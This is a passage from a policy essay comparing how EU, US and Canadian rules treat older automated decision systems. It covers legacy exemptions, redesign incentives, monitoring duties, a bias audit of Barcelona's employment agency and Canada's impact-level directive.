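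Changing what a system ranks people by would probably count as a design change, but moving the cut-off score might not. Changing how a contractor is paid probably wouldn't count, because it doesn't change the software. An agency also might not trigger the rules by running the same software on ten times as many people, even though Robodebt did its damage through that kind of growth.

Vought's American memorandum is better on this point. It counts a significant change in a system's context or scope as a modification if the change makes earlier tests misleading, and agencies must then reassess the system.

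### Why an operator might leave an old system alone

Suppose that in December 2027 a company has an older hiring system with five years of useful life left. A redesign would save €100,000 a year, after the redesign's own costs. But it would also bring the system under the Act, and complying would cost €300,000 at first and €50,000 a year. Over five years, the redesign would save €500,000 and compliance would cost €550,000, so the company keeps the old system, which it would have redesigned without the Act.

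A public authority with the same system, however, has to spend the €300,000 by August 2030 anyway. Redesigning in December 2027 would save it about €267,000 over the next 32 months and add about €133,000 in running costs. It would still save money overall, even after paying some interest on the early spending. A fixed deadline therefore removes much of the reason to delay a redesign.

An authority may still have reason to wait until 2030. If the main benefit of a redesign is fewer false accusations, most of the gain goes to claimants. An authority that would itself save only €40,000 a year would lose money by acting earlier. It might also plan to replace the system in 2030 and see no point in improving it first.

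The same incentive can discourage small repairs. An official who wants to retrain a biased model may have to ask a lawyer whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If the lawyer is unsure, the safest legal choice is to leave the bias uncorrected.

The trigger could instead depend on a change's effects. Caputo proposes that American agencies follow a new public process when an updated model in effect amends the rule it applies. For example, an agency could run last year's 10,000 cases through both versions. If 20 results changed, it would record the reasons and carry on, but if 2,000 changed, it would need a full review. This trigger still requires an update, so only monitoring can catch a model that becomes unfair because its applicants have changed, as may have happened in Amsterdam.

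### Monitoring duties and an audit in Barcelona

The AI Act requires both the company that provides a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it to monitor the system. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Under Article 26, the user must monitor how the system operates, give competent people authority to oversee it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the user has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

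An older system is exempt from all of these requirements until its deadline or redesign. The exemption covers both expensive changes to the software and the duty to check whether the software needs changing.

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city council's public employment agency, shows what an auditor may find in a system already in use. The agency's staff use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for job candidates and draw up shortlists for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each matching a candidate to a vacancy. She works for Eticas, the firm that conducted the audit and sells such audits.

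Overall, the agency treated men and women almost equally. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, it shortlisted women at 0.786 times the men's rate, just below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign. Non-binary candidates, of whom there were only 285, were shortlisted less than a third as often as men. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

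The audit could not establish what caused the differences in shortlisting. TalentClue would not tell the auditors or the agency how it matches and ranks candidates. Staff can filter searches by age and gender, but the agency kept no record of the search terms they chose or of why they rejected candidates. The auditors also had no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, so some of the differences may have had legitimate causes.

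The agency does not record which candidates a search leaves out. Suppose 500 men and 500 women are suitable for a job, and the search returns 100 of the men and 60 of the women. Staff then shortlist one in ten of each group, which is ten men and six women. An auditor who sees only the candidates the search returned will find that men and women were shortlisted at the same rate, although a suitable man was 1.7 times as likely as a suitable woman to reach the shortlist.

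A right to inspect TalentClue's code would not be enough, because the auditors also needed the agency's own records of searches, results and reasons, which an auditor can only see if the agency kept them. A duty to keep logs for six months would also fall short, because the audit covered five years. Over those years the gap between men and women in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, so an audit of any single year would have been misleading about the others.

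Under the amended Act, providers and users that meet strict conditions may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, but they may not let other parties see the data. An outside auditor would so have to send tests for the agency to run, as journalists did in Amsterdam. Equality bodies can also obtain documents about a system through the national authority that supervises the AI market, but only those the Act requires, and an exempt older system may have none.

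New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but Galdón-Clavell cites 2024 research that found only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit report.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019) applies to federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. Unlike the American memorandum, it covers simple rules as well as machine learning, so a scheme like Robodebt would fall within it.

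Before putting a system into production, a department fills in a questionnaire about the decision, the people affected and the data. The answers place the system at one of four levels, from Level I for decisions that have little effect and are easily reversed to Level IV for decisions that may do severe and permanent harm. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The department must publish the completed assessment, monitor results and update the assessment if the system's function or scope changes.

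From Level II upwards, the department also needs a peer review by a qualified expert and must publish it or a summary. The expert can come from a university or another part of government, so the review may be more independent than the American one. But the department chooses the expert, and a single review before launch cannot detect problems that appear later.

Canada's directive originally left out systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020. A 2025 revision gave existing systems a year, until June 2026, to meet its new requirements, whether or not they were being redesigned. Systems in a test environment are exempt, but a pilot that makes real decisions is in production, so the directive should still apply to it.

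Publication makes some breaches easy to spot. If a department uses a system and has published no assessment, it has either broken the rule or decided that the rule does not apply. But outsiders can notice the missing assessment only if they know that the system exists. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued the directive, is responsible for enforcing it, so the government is again supervising itself.

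### Should old systems be spared?

| | United States | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings an old system under the rules | Being high-impact | A significant design change, or the public-authority deadline | Being used for administrative decisions, with some older systems left out at first |
| Deadline | April 3, 2026 | 2 August 2030 for public authorities, otherwise none | June 2026 for the latest requirements |
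| Independent check | A reviewer inside the agency | Market authorities can investigate, and some systems need outside assessment | Peer review from Level II upwards |
| Main exemption | Limited pilots and waivers | Older systems without a significant design change | Systems in test environments |
| Sanction | The agency must stop using the AI | Fines, though each country decides whether public bodies can be fined | Administrative measures by the Treasury Board |

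Complying can cost more for an old system than for a new one. The people who built the old system may have left, and perhaps nobody knows where its training data came from. A benefits agency that has to switch off its software may be unable to pay people the following month. Vendors can also complain that they set their prices before the rules existed.

A strict deadline can also backfire. If officials must switch off a high-impact system that misses the deadline, they have a strong reason to decide that the system is not high-impact. The American results are consistent with this, although some of the new labels were probably correct.

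A false accusation does the same harm whether the software is new or old. Old systems, such as the IRS's risk scores from 2001, may also need more scrutiny because the world has changed since they were designed. If only new systems have to comply, agencies will have a reason to keep buying old ones. A European benefits system that was already running in August 2026 has until August 2030 to comply, and Robodebt lasted only a little longer than those four years.

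The arguments about cost and continuity are much stronger against redesigning a system than against monitoring it. An agency can keep logs, check a random sample of decisions and tell people how to appeal without interrupting payments, but it may need several years to replace a model or reconstruct its documentation. A better law would therefore set two deadlines, perhaps six months for monitoring and appeals and three years for the rest. Very small agencies could share a monitor, since a town that decides only 200 cases a year doesn't have 384 files to check.

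Such a law would also reduce the incentive to leave a bad system alone. The operator would already be paying for monitoring, so a redesign would add less to its costs, and the published error rates would make doing nothing harder to defend. The longer period should end early if the agency extends the system to more people or new kinds of decision, because an agency can repair an old system without enlarging it.
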